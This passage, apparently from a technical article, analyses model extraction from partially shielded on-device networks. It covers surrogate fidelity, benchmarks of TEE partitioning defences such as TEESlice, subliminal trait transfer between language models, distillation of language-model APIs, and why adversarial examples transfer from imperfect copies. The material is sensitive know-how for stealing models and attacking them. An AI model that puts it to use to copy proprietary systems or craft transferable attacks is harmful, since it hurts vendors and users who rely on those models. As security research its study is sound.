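Natural data may also be more varied than "photos of leaves" suggests. People accidentally photograph their thumbs, their pets and the pavement, and a general chatbot receives code, poetry and dozens of languages. The more varied the record, the fewer inputs count as unfamiliar and the smaller the density ratio is likely to be for any new use. There is still reason for caution, because Voita and colleagues found that even a broad mixture of 20 million tokens left most neurons in some layers unused, and an attacker with a few thousand recordings has far less data.

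The argument also depends on the attacker being passive. An attacker who chose unusual photos or injected vectors would fill some of the gaps in the record. Even then, training on examples may not recover the block. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof about methods that use examples only through noisy averages, as gradient descent does. For deep networks with random weights, the number of examples these methods need grows exponentially with depth. The proof doesn't cover networks trained for a task, which may be much easier to imitate.

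## How replacements behave on unfamiliar inputs

A replacement can go wrong on unfamiliar inputs because of gaps in the record, but only experiments can show how often it does. Jagielski and colleagues made many copies of one classifier and compared the outputs on ordinary images, adversarial images and noise.

### Copies that differ only by chance

The copies come from the Fashion-MNIST experiment whose results on test pictures were described earlier. A training program uses seeds, numbers that each fix a sequence of random choices, to set a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Jagielski and colleagues reused the victim's seeds for both, one or neither of these, and repeated each run ten times.

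Each adversarial picture was a test picture with every pixel shifted by about a tenth of its range, in whichever direction raised the attacked model's error. The noise pictures had uniformly random pixels.

| Inputs | Both seeds reused | Only example order | Only starting weights | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial pictures | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
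| Noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Reusing only one seed didn't help. Reusing both reduced disagreement on the unfamiliar pictures, but it was still 26% on the adversarial pictures and 34% on noise, even though only the GPU's arithmetic could vary.

When two copies disagree about a picture, at most one of them matches the victim. If they agree on a share A of the pictures, their average fidelity is therefore at most

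A + (1 − A)/2 = (1 + A)/2

For noise, with neither seed reused, the upper limit on average fidelity is 80%. Actual fidelity may be much lower, because copies can also agree on an answer that the victim doesn't give. (The paper describes the percentages in the table both as agreement between copies and as fidelity to the victim. If they measure fidelity, the figure for noise is about 60%.) Since all the copies learned from the same labels, their disagreements must be due to chance.

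These were whole small classifiers that learned only from the victim's final answers. The leaf app's owner has less to copy and more detailed targets, so the percentages don't apply to the app's surrogate. The surrogate may well still agree less on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, where agreement is good.

### Five kinds of unfamiliar input

Off-distribution inputs are rare in ordinary use but otherwise have little in common. For the leaf app, a street sign comes from a new domain, and a leaf photographed through a wet lens is a corrupted version of a normal input. A leaf with a disease that turns up once in a thousand photos is a rare but valid case. Random pixels are also off-distribution, as are photos that someone has altered to change the label.

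Low agreement with the original network on noise matters little to a gardener using the app, because gardeners never photograph noise and noise has no correct label. It does matter to someone who wants functional equivalence, or to a vendor who has hidden a trigger in such inputs.

Agreement on noise is also hard to interpret. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, cite studies in which one label dominated deep networks' predictions on noise. If two unrelated classifiers each independently label three quarters of all noise images "bag", they agree on at least 56% of the images.

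A surrogate that always labels the rare disease "healthy" can still have 99.9% fidelity in ordinary use, but a grower whose whole crop has the disease gets a wrong answer every time. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that when a simplified model is wrong in a rare region, even a modest shift of the inputs towards that region exposes the error. Jagielski and colleagues found that copies matched the victim model most easily on the most typical pictures of each class.

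In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict Californian house prices using data from the middle 80% of incomes, and trained a linear model to mimic the network. The linear model explained about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions for those incomes and for the top tenth, but only 29% for the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network being less linear there. Part of the drop may also come from using a relative measure, because small errors count for more where the network's predictions vary little. In the top tenth, the linear model matched the network as closely as it did for the middle 80%, but predicted the real prices better than the network did.

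Corrupted photos are closer to ordinary use, since water can get on a camera lens. Agreement on them can still be poor. Stanton and colleagues' student networks disagreed with their teacher on 40% of heavily altered pictures that they had trained on. When an attacker chooses the alterations, it doesn't matter how often they occur in ordinary use. Agreement on a fixed set of altered pictures doesn't measure whether alterations made on the surrogate also fool the victim.

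### Simplified models that fail outside their data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified one component of a network and left the rest intact, which is closer to the leaf app's situation. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, use such simplified models as proxies that are easier to understand, and hope that the original behaves in the same way.

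In one task, a small two-layer transformer completed sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}. It was trained on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and had to predict the right closing bracket at least ten places after the opening one. The tests used patterns of opening and closing seen in training, new patterns, and deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer, which finds the matching bracket by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one. They tried three methods:

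- keep only the directions in which keys and queries vary most, judged from 1,000 training sequences
- replace each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones
- give all the attention to the single best match, which requires no data

A simplified model that kept only four of the 32 directions matched the original's answers nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. On deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model missed some of the cases the original got right. Another proxy, which attended only to the best match, was faithful everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. A proxy can therefore diverge from the original by being more accurate as well as less accurate.

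The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Four-layer transformers were trained on Java functions and tested on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement with the original model was consistently lower in the new languages, but not visibly lower on Java with deeper nesting than in training. The worst case was characters in words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy such words, cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. These figures count only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

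Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications keep strong features and lose weak ones that the model needs in harder cases. For a trained replacement, the equivalent of a weak feature would be a direction that hardly varies in the recorded data. But the simplifications discard information on purpose, whereas a replacement block can have as much capacity as the original. The experiments also used small models and simplified one component at a time, so they don't show how far a well-trained replacement in a large model would diverge from the original.

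### Later work on proxy fidelity

A transcoder is a replacement block built for study. It reproduces a block's output from the block's input, using a small number of active features at a time. A related tool, the sparse autoencoder, reproduces an activation from itself. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses why both become less faithful when inputs change.

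In their account, a proxy learns the directions that familiar activations use most, and new inputs use others. Let D be the distance between the two sets of directions. The avoidable error on new inputs, beyond what the best set of the same size would leave, satisfies

(γ/2) D² ≤ avoidable error ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) D²

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the average squared sizes of the new activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the drop in average squared size from the last direction in the best set to the first one outside it. If γ is above zero, any mismatch increases the error. The bound covers only the error from confining activations to a limited set of directions, so it doesn't apply directly to a replacement block that can produce activations in every direction.

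Lim and colleagues also realign a proxy using activations recorded on the new inputs, without needing correct labels. In their tests, this worked at least as well as retraining on those inputs. By analogy, an owner who still has the phone could improve a replacement by recording activations on the new kind of photo.

The owner could also tell when that is necessary, because the TEE supplies the correct z for any photo. Someone who uses the surrogate without the phone has no such check. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses a similar check, in which a sparse autoencoder's error helps decide when to rely on the autoencoder. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that this error is often larger on unfamiliar inputs.

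A low error in a proxy's output doesn't guarantee that the whole model behaves the same, even on familiar text. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders had a middling output error but changed the model's predictions more than any of the alternatives built from the block's own neurons did.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists proxy fidelity as an open problem. Its standard is stricter than matching answers, because a proxy may give the same outputs as the original by a different method. The absence of a mechanism in the proxy therefore doesn't show that the original lacks it. This doesn't matter to someone who is copying a product and only needs the answers to match.

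In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on simple tasks where several rules fit the training data perfectly but give different answers outside it. Attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar ones, so internal activations can carry information that the final answers don't. But choosing between a few known rules in models they had trained themselves is much easier than reproducing an unknown block.

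### Copies trained on nonsense

Krishna and colleagues trained copies on unnatural inputs and tested them on natural ones, the reverse of the usual situation. The models they copied were versions of BERT-large, a public language model, fine-tuned for particular tasks. The copies also started from BERT-large.

A copy trained only on random sequences of words judged whether real film reviews were positive or negative with 90.1% accuracy and 92.8% fidelity, compared with the victim's accuracy of 93.1%. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 76.3% accuracy against the victim's 85.8%. The method failed altogether on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, when it used random words.

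The most informative results are for SQuAD, where the model answers a question by picking words from a passage. Krishna and colleagues trained one copy on random words and another on real Wikipedia passages with nonsensical questions. They also trained five victims that differed only in their random seeds. The F1 scores below measure the overlap between two answers, from 0 (none) to 100 (identical).

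| Test questions | Between the five victims | Copy trained on Wikipedia passages, and its victim | Copy trained on random words, and its victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SQuAD questions | 90.4 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| New questions of the copy's training kind | 53.0 (Wikipedia), 41.2 (random words) | 59.2 | 50.5 |

Both copies matched the victim much better on real questions, which they had never seen, than on new nonsense questions like those they trained on, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. The victims also disagreed with one another on nonsense questions, which suggests that their answers depend heavily on chance and follow no general rule that a copy could learn. On real questions, the task leads different models towards the same answer.

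The copies matched their victim model more closely on nonsense inputs than separately trained victims matched one another, so they learned something specific to their victim. On real questions, however, they matched it less closely than a victim trained with another seed would.

### Learning from unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that were not trained, but the spare outputs still changed because they depended on the same inner layers. A student network then learned to reproduce only the spare outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student still identified over half of the test digits correctly. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a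 Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a version of the experiment in which the student's training inputs were 60,000 images of random noise.

This works if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and G the table of sensitivities of the spare outputs to the weights. To first order, the teacher's spare outputs differ from the student's by GΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a multiple of GᵀGΔ, where Gᵀ is G with rows and columns swapped. Since

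Δ · (GᵀGΔ) = ‖GΔ‖² ≥ 0

the step never points away from the teacher's weights. Moving towards them also changes the digit outputs, although the student never trains on those. A student with other starting weights can match the spare outputs without coming any closer to the teacher's way of recognising digits.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network. The student's accuracy was 75.2% with shared starting weights and 9.5% without, which is no better than guessing. The student learned more from random noise than from real digits. They explain that noise produces activity along all the directions in the inner layers, while digits do so along only some. This reasoning implies that natural inputs are a poor choice for copying a network's behavior on all inputs.

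Subliminal learning can also partly pass on a precise function. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a language model to imitate a small random network that turns four whole numbers into four others. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, with all digits removed. The student never saw the task, but its answers explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. On off-distribution inputs, the student's figure fell to 29%.

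### What made the copies generalise

Pretraining made a large difference in Krishna and colleagues' tests. They trained QANet, a small network without BERT's pretraining, on the victim's SQuAD answers. It scored 79.5 for accuracy when trained with real questions but only 55.9 with random words, while a copy that started from BERT scored 79.1 with random words. Copies didn't have to start from the same pretrained model as the victim. Those built on XLNet, a stronger public model, were more accurate than those built on BERT. These scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether XLNet also improved fidelity.

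Sharing a teacher's weights matters more for passing on its arbitrary habits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small language models a preference for an animal and trained students on number sequences that these models wrote. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model in the Pythia family, 97% of students favoured the animal more than every control student did. Among those, the probability of naming it typically rose by 35.3 percentage points. The figures were 47% and 6.0 points when teacher and student had the same initial weights but a different order of pretraining data, and 19% and 0.8 points when the initial weights also differed. Habits can therefore pass between language models without shared weights, but the effect is much weaker.

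Training on more detailed teacher outputs also helped. Dubiński and colleagues' student learned the number task only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens. A student trained only on the teacher's chosen tokens learned the answer format, but its answers explained none of the variation. Some skills need less detail. On a letter-counting task, training on chosen tokens raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. On counts outside the teacher's training range, that student's accuracy was only 11.1%.

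The boundary activations give the leaf app's owner detailed outputs, and the owner may also have a good starting point if the vendor fine-tuned a public model. Passive collection doesn't supply the broad range of inputs that worked best in the digit experiment. A replacement with detailed outputs and a good starting point could still do well on unusual leaves, but measuring its error on garden photos would not show whether it does.

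## When task accuracy is enough to copy a product

A rival who wants to sell a copy of the leaf app has little reason to care how the surrogate handles street signs or random pixels, because customers judge a product on the inputs they give it. If those inputs resemble the ones the rival recorded, and customers prefer correct answers to the original's mistakes, the rival only needs a surrogate that is accurate on the deployment distribution. Customers would not pay extra for fidelity on unfamiliar inputs or for functional equivalence.

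### How far the argument holds

Customers judge a product on their own inputs, and they give some inputs more weight than others. Suppose a missed disease costs a grower $500 and a false alarm costs $5. A surrogate with 98% task accuracy makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 photos, which cost its users $100 if they are all false alarms and $10,000 if they are all missed diseases.

Customers' inputs are less certain to resemble the recorded ones. The deployment distribution includes photos from all the app's users, whereas the phone's owner has 5,000 photos from one camera, one summer and perhaps one garden. Fifty photos of the same rose bush are less useful for training a replacement than photos of fifty different bushes. The owner can test whether the surrogate still matches the app by running photos from other gardens through both and comparing the labels.

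Most buyers would prefer correct answers to copies of the app's mistakes, so the rival can keep training the surrogate on correctly labelled photos from any source, even if this makes its answers less like the app's.

Recent disputes between AI companies also centre on capabilities. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to improve their own models. Moon (2026), in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, reports similar accusations by the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September, and Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports one by OpenAI against Moonshot. These are all the accusers' accounts. They illustrate the difference between accuracy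 and fidelity, but they aren't evidence about replacement blocks, because they concern whole models that the accused companies could only query from outside. Anthropic complains that competitors acquire powerful capabilities at low cost, and adds that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A copy without them would answer some dangerous requests that the original refuses, and many of its customers might never notice.

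### Five ways of splitting a model

The main evidence on partitioned models is the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They chose one system from each of their five groups and mostly used the settings its designers recommended:

- DarkneTZ hides the last layer.
- Serdab hides the first four layers.
- Magnitude hides the largest 1% of the weights.
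- Soter hides a random 20% of the layers and disguises the others.
- ShadowNet hides the ReLUs and disguises the convolutions.

The main results cover three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16) on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and UTKFace), for a total of 12 cases. STL-10 has ten kinds of object, like CIFAR-10, and UTKFace has photos of faces, which the models sort into four racial categories. The victims all started from public pretrained models.

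The attacker copies whatever weights the design exposes into a public model with the same architecture, then trains that model on the victim's labels. The attacker is limited to 1% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is fewer than 500 labelled images. The only difference in the fully shielded baseline is that the attacker has none of the victim's weights to copy.

Zhang and colleagues measure the theft by task accuracy, fidelity and transfer rate, which is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. The table gives all three for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Its second column shows the ratio of the surrogates' accuracy to the baseline's, averaged over the 12 cases.

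| Design | Accuracy relative to baseline, 12 cases | Accuracy, ResNet18 | Fidelity, ResNet18 | Transfer rate, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 4.28 | 95.91% | 99.72% | 100% |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 91.58% | 98.24% | 100% |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 93.94% | 96.14% | – |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 87.55% | 88.97% | 100% |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 89.92% | 91.14% | 99.73% |
| Soter | 3.76 | 92.61% | 93.93% | 99.73% |
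| Everything hidden | 1.00 | 19.88% | 20.16% | 9.12% |

(The dash is there because the published transfer rates for Serdab are identical to its fidelity figures, evidently by mistake.)

The surrogates reached 3.76 to 4.28 times the accuracy of the fully shielded baseline, but these ratios depend heavily on how low the baseline is. On UTKFace, the baseline is above 45%, so even a perfect surrogate would score little more than twice as much. On VGG16 with CIFAR-100, it is 10.93%, and the unprotected model scores almost seven times as much. Average accuracy over the 12 cases was 24% for the fully shielded baseline, between 73% and 79% for the five designs, and 84% for the unprotected model.

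Whether such a surrogate is good enough to sell depends on the market. The original ResNet18 gets 4.5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. The surrogate made from the Serdab version gets 6.1% wrong, which many customers would accept. The one made from the DarkneTZ version gets 12.5% wrong, nearly three times as many as the original.

### Do the three measures agree?

Fidelity, averaged over the same 12 cases, was 90% for ShadowNet, 87% for Serdab, 86% for DarkneTZ, 82% for Magnitude and 78% for Soter. The baseline was 25%. The five rank in the same order by relative accuracy, with ShadowNet protecting worst and Soter best.

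The agreement is weaker than it looks, though. The plain average accuracies for Serdab, DarkneTZ and ShadowNet differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, and ShadowNet's is third instead of first. ShadowNet's fidelity figures are also doubtful. The table lists a surrogate with 98.24% fidelity to a victim that is right on 95.47% of pictures. That surrogate must be right on at least 93.71%, but its listed accuracy is 91.58%, so the fidelity and accuracy figures can't describe the same surrogate on the same pictures.

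The ranking also depends on which networks are tested. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, added ResNet34 and VGG19, which brought the number of cases averaged to 20. Relative accuracy then ranged from 3.85 for Magnitude to 4.56 for ShadowNet, and Soter fell from the best protection to the third best.

Magnitude's improvement comes largely from two cases on ResNet34, where exposing 99% of the weights gave the attacker almost no advantage. Its surrogates reached 14.31% on CIFAR-10 and 45.87% on UTKFace, against baselines of 12.07% and 46.16%. But on CIFAR-100, with the same network and defence, the surrogate reached 74.68% against a baseline of 17.22%. A vendor could not have predicted this difference from the design alone.

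Transfer rates differ little between the designs. Leaving out Serdab, the averages over the original 12 cases lie between 96% and 99%, and DarkneTZ has the highest. A design can largely prevent a usable copy and still leave the original open to attack. With Soter protecting AlexNet on UTKFace, the surrogate was right on 58.86% of faces, only about ten points above the baseline, and its fidelity was 60.17%. Yet 92.71% of the adversarial examples made using it fooled the victim, compared with 9.33% for the baseline.

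### What the benchmark can say about replacement blocks

The attacker in these tests used exposed weights and queried labels but did not train on pairs of boundary activations. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a replacement block like the leaf app's.

They probably understate the danger in one respect. An attacker who also has the boundary activations can ignore them, so the best attack that uses both the activations and the final output is at least as good as the best attack that uses the final output alone. How much better it is remains an open question. In the tests of SOLID, training on recorded vectors worked about as well as training on the victim's final output.

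The results may overstate how easily a product can be copied, because the victim models were all derived from public models and the attacker started from the same ones. If a vendor trains its network from scratch on private data, the hidden weights may be much harder to fill in from a few hundred labels.

The benchmark is also built on the assumption that customers' inputs resemble the recorded ones. Zhang and colleagues scored every surrogate on each dataset's own test pictures, which are much like the training pictures. Their results show that a thief can reach high accuracy on familiar inputs with very little data, but not that the surrogate would stay accurate for customers with different inputs.

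### TEESlice

Hiding more of the model would help, but usually only when almost all of it is hidden. For each case, Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest hidden part that brought the surrogate's accuracy down to the baseline. When they hid layers from the output end, they had to put 82% of the computation in the TEE on average, and the other ways of choosing what to hide needed between 91% and 95%. The amount also varied unpredictably. For AlexNet, hiding the last 39% was enough on STL-10 and UTKFace, but they had to hide everything on both CIFAR datasets.

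They blame the order in which vendors work. A vendor normally trains the whole model on private data and then decides what to hide, so even the exposed weights were trained on that data. TEESlice, their remedy, reverses the order. The vendor keeps the weights of a public pretrained network, the backbone, fixed and adds small private layers, called slices, that carry information from one backbone layer to a later one. The vendor trains only the slices on the private data.

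At first, there is a slice between every two backbone layers that are fewer than three steps apart. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to. During training, a learned number scales each slice's output, and a low number means the slice has little influence. The vendor removes the slices with the lowest numbers, retrains the rest and repeats this as long as the model keeps at least 99% of the original's accuracy.

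The slices run in the TEE, together with the backbone's non-linear steps. The GPU does the backbone's linear steps on masked activations, as in Tramèr and Boneh's design. The TEE can also check the GPU's work cheaply. For a layer with weights W, it picks a secret random vector s and computes Ws in advance. When the GPU returns a result y, which should equal hᵀW, the TEE tests whether

y · s = h · (Ws)

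For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, this check takes 256 multiplications instead of 16,384. A wrong y passes only if its error happens to be perpendicular to s, which is hidden from the GPU.

The weights outside the TEE are already public and the masks hide the activations, so someone trying to copy the product has little to use beyond the app's labels.

In the benchmark, surrogates of models protected by TEESlice reached 1.23 times the baseline's accuracy on average. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate's accuracy was 31.40%, compared with 19.88% for the baseline. The difference may not come from the exposed weights, because the attacker on TEESlice trained a copy of the backbone with its slices, while the attacker in the baseline trained a copy of the victim's original architecture. When Zhang and colleagues had both attackers train the public backbone, the one facing TEESlice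 did only 0.76% better.

The TEE had to do 4.95% of the computation on average, or 3.44% over the 20 cases that Li and colleagues report. On a desktop computer, the protected models processed between 41 and 86 images a second, against fewer than eight when the whole model ran in the TEE. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, but ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%.

These speeds don't include the time needed to prepare the masks. The TEE may use each mask only once, and working out a mask's effect on the layer beforehand takes about as much computation as running the layer. The vendor can do this on a server and send the results, but reviewers of the paper worried that a heavily used device would run out of prepared masks. This extra computation also led other designers to take the shortcut that Saini and colleagues exploited.

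Language models pose a further problem, because their attention layers multiply two activations together. If the TEE masks q with r and k with s, the GPU returns

(q + r) · (k + s) = q·k + q·s + r·k + r·s

The TEE can compute r·s in advance, but q·s and r·k depend on the user's input and take as much work as the original product. Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention layers with a simpler kind that multiplies activations only by weights. They tried the slices on vision transformers, which use attention to classify images. The slices made up about 0.09% of the computation and accuracy hardly changed, but these tests measured accuracy and computation, not resistance to theft. They tested theft on BART, an older language model. Over three tasks, surrogates averaged 55.5% accuracy with TEESlice, 56.1% with everything hidden and 81.5% with nothing hidden.

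### Where accuracy on recorded inputs falls short

For partitions that leave readable activations outside the TEE, a copy can be good enough to sell and still disappoint some of its buyers.

One reason is that the rival may enter a new market. Suppose downy mildew appears in 1% of the recorded photos, and the surrogate recognises it 40% of the time while the app recognises it 90% of the time. On all other photos, both are right 90% of the time. In the original market, the surrogate's accuracy is 89.5%, half a point below the app's. In a wine region where 40% of photos show downy mildew, the surrogate's accuracy drops to 70% while the app's stays at 90%. A new season can also lower the surrogate's accuracy, since photos recorded in July include no spring leaves. The rival can fix these problems by recording more photos or paying a pathologist to label some, though this takes time and money.

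Rare inputs with serious consequences are harder to deal with, because the rival may not know there is anything to repair. For example, a disease that growers must report to the authorities might turn up in one photo in 2,000. A record of 5,000 photos would contain two or three examples on average, and would have about an 8% chance of containing none. A surrogate that never recognises the disease would lose at most 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. To be 95% confident that the surrogate misses fewer than one case in ten, the rival would have to see it get 29 cases right in a row, which would take about 58,000 photos from ordinary use. The vendor may have trained the app on a special collection of such cases. The surrogate may have picked up that ability anyway, but the rival can't tell from its accuracy on recorded photos.

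Some customers also rely on a model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 73% confidence, about 73% are right. Suppose only two labels are in contention for a photo and their scores differ by g. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities then gives the leading label

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

which is 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. A surrogate that doubles every gap gives the same labels as the app, so it has the same task accuracy and 100% fidelity. But where a calibrated app would report 73%, the surrogate reports 88% and is still right only 73% of the time. A grower who sprays whenever confidence exceeds 80% would spray far too often. This particular fault is easy to correct by halving all the scores, and the phone's owner can detect it by comparing the surrogate's scores with t(z). A copier who sees only labels would need correctly labelled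 photos to find it.

Finally, a customer may have built other systems around the original's mistakes. Suppose a nursery photographs 1,000 leaves a week, of which 100 have rust. The app also labels 40 mildewed leaves as rust, so it reports 140, and the nursery's ordering software subtracts 40 before it buys fungicide. If the nursery switches to a surrogate that doesn't make this mistake, the software will reduce a correct count of 100 to 60 and order too little. The more accurate product is worse for this customer, so the rival needs fidelity to win the sale, but only on the leaves the nursery photographs, not on every input the app could receive.

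## Why adversarial examples transfer from an imperfect replacement

The nursery that wants its diseased plants labelled "healthy" needs adversarial examples that fool the original app. Surrogates tend to be least reliable on such photos. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of one classifier agreed on only about 67% of adversarial pictures. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, one surrogate that matched the victim's answers on just 60% of ordinary pictures had a transfer rate above 90%.

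Adversarial examples can transfer from an imperfect surrogate partly because the transfer rate counts any wrong answer from the app, while fidelity counts only answers that match the surrogate's. Suppose the nursery makes 100 adversarial photos of mildewed leaves, and the surrogate calls all of them rust. The app calls 40 of them rust, 50 blight and 10 mildew. The surrogate's fidelity on these photos is 40%, but its transfer rate is 90%. The two models only need to share a direction in which a small change causes an error, even if their outputs differ.

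### A shared harmful direction

The loss of a model on a photo is a number that grows as the model moves away from the correct label. Its gradient is the direction, among the photo's 3,072 numbers, in which the loss rises fastest. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss and ĝ that of the surrogate's. An attacker who can't compute g moves the photo a distance ε along ĝ instead. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, show that to first order

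increase in the victim's loss ≈ ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. An attacker who knew the victim's weights would move along g and gain ε‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the best possible effect that the surrogate's gradient achieves.

A surrogate's gradient can be useful for an attack even if its cosine with the victim's gradient is modest. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, and it is negative half the time. Moving an input along a surrogate gradient that has a cosine of 0.25 with the victim's, an angle of about 76 degrees, does 14 times as much harm as moving it the same distance in a random direction with a cosine of 0.018.

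Suppose mildew leads rust by 0.5 on some photo, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and the lead shrinks by 2 for each unit of distance along the victim's gradient. An attacker who knows that gradient needs a change of length 0.25. An attacker who follows the replacement's gradient instead needs a change four times as long if the cosine between the two gradients is 0.25, and about 55 times as long if it is 0.018. Spread evenly over the photo, the three changes are about 1, 5 and 64 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Few people would notice 5 steps, but 64 would spoil the picture. The first-order formula would probably fail long before 64 steps.

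Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value rather than the total length of the change. The best first-order attack then shifts every value by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the surrogate has the right sign for pixel values that make up 62.5% of the victim's gradient, counted by absolute size, the shifts to the remaining values subtract 37.5%, leaving 25% of the best possible effect. A surrogate can therefore have the wrong sign for a large part of the gradient and still be useful to an attacker.

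### What a replacement block has to get right

In the leaf app, the surrogate and the victim share most of their layers, which helps to align their gradients. By the chain rule,

g = Eᵀ Bᵀ q and ĝ = Eᵀ Rᵀ q̂

Here E, B and R are the sensitivity tables of e, the shielded block and the replacement block. The vectors q and q̂ give the change in each model's loss per unit change in each entry of t's input. E is the same in both models, and q̂ is close to q if the replacement's output is close to z and doesn't switch any ReLU in t. The main difference is between R and B.

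Both gradients are also mixtures of the same 128 patterns, the rows of E. If e were equally sensitive to 128 perpendicular patterns, even a random mixture would typically have a cosine with magnitude 1/√128, or about 0.09, five times the value for a random direction in the whole photo. The sign would still be random, so the replacement has to learn something about the block to be reliably useful.

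A replacement can give wrong outputs and still have nearly the same gradient direction as the original, as the linear layer with weights (3, 2) shows. Its replacements, with weights (2.5, 2.5) and (4.5, 0.5), fitted the recordings but gave wrong outputs whenever the two inputs differed. A linear layer's gradient is its list of weights, and the cosines between the original's weights and the replacements' are 0.98 and 0.89. An adversarial example made on either replacement would therefore shift the input in nearly the direction that changes the original's output most.

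This is not guaranteed. Weights of (−5, 10) fit the same recordings perfectly but have a cosine of only 0.12. An attack on that replacement would mostly exploit the replacement's errors, because the replacement is steepest in a direction that the recordings left undetermined. A close fit to natural activations makes transfer likely only if the training method and starting weights also give reasonable slopes in the directions missing from the recordings.

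### Tests of the alignment account

Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s and on detectors of malicious Android apps. For the digits, they trained victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 examples, without querying the victims. The larger the cosine between the two models' gradients, the closer an attack made on the surrogate came to doing as much damage as one made directly on the victim.

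They also found that a victim with large gradients is more vulnerable whatever surrogate the attacker uses, because ‖g‖ multiplies the whole effect. Simple surrogates, kept smooth by a penalty on large weights, worked better on average than complex ones, even when they had only a fifth of the training data. A complex surrogate's loss varies more from one training set to another, so an attack is more likely to find a weakness that exists only in that surrogate. The tasks had only two labels, and most of the models were much simpler than modern networks.

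*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) provides a more direct test because it controls gradient alignment. It describes 16 pairs of small digit classifiers, half trained to have parallel input gradients and half to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

Models can share more than one adversarial direction. For one pair of small networks, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports an average of 44 mutually perpendicular perturbations per input that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the victim. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2, but the ordinary gradient attack still transferred 68% of the time.

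### Perpendicular gradients that still transfer

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers on 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. The cosines between different models' gradients were close to zero, yet adversarial examples made on one model fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time, which seems to contradict the formula.

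One reason may be that images have so many dimensions. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has about 150,000 values, so two random directions typically have a cosine of 0.0026. A cosine of 0.02 is small, but it is almost eight times that. The changes were also large, typically about 23 brightness steps per pixel value, and a large change can have a considerable effect even when the cosine is small.

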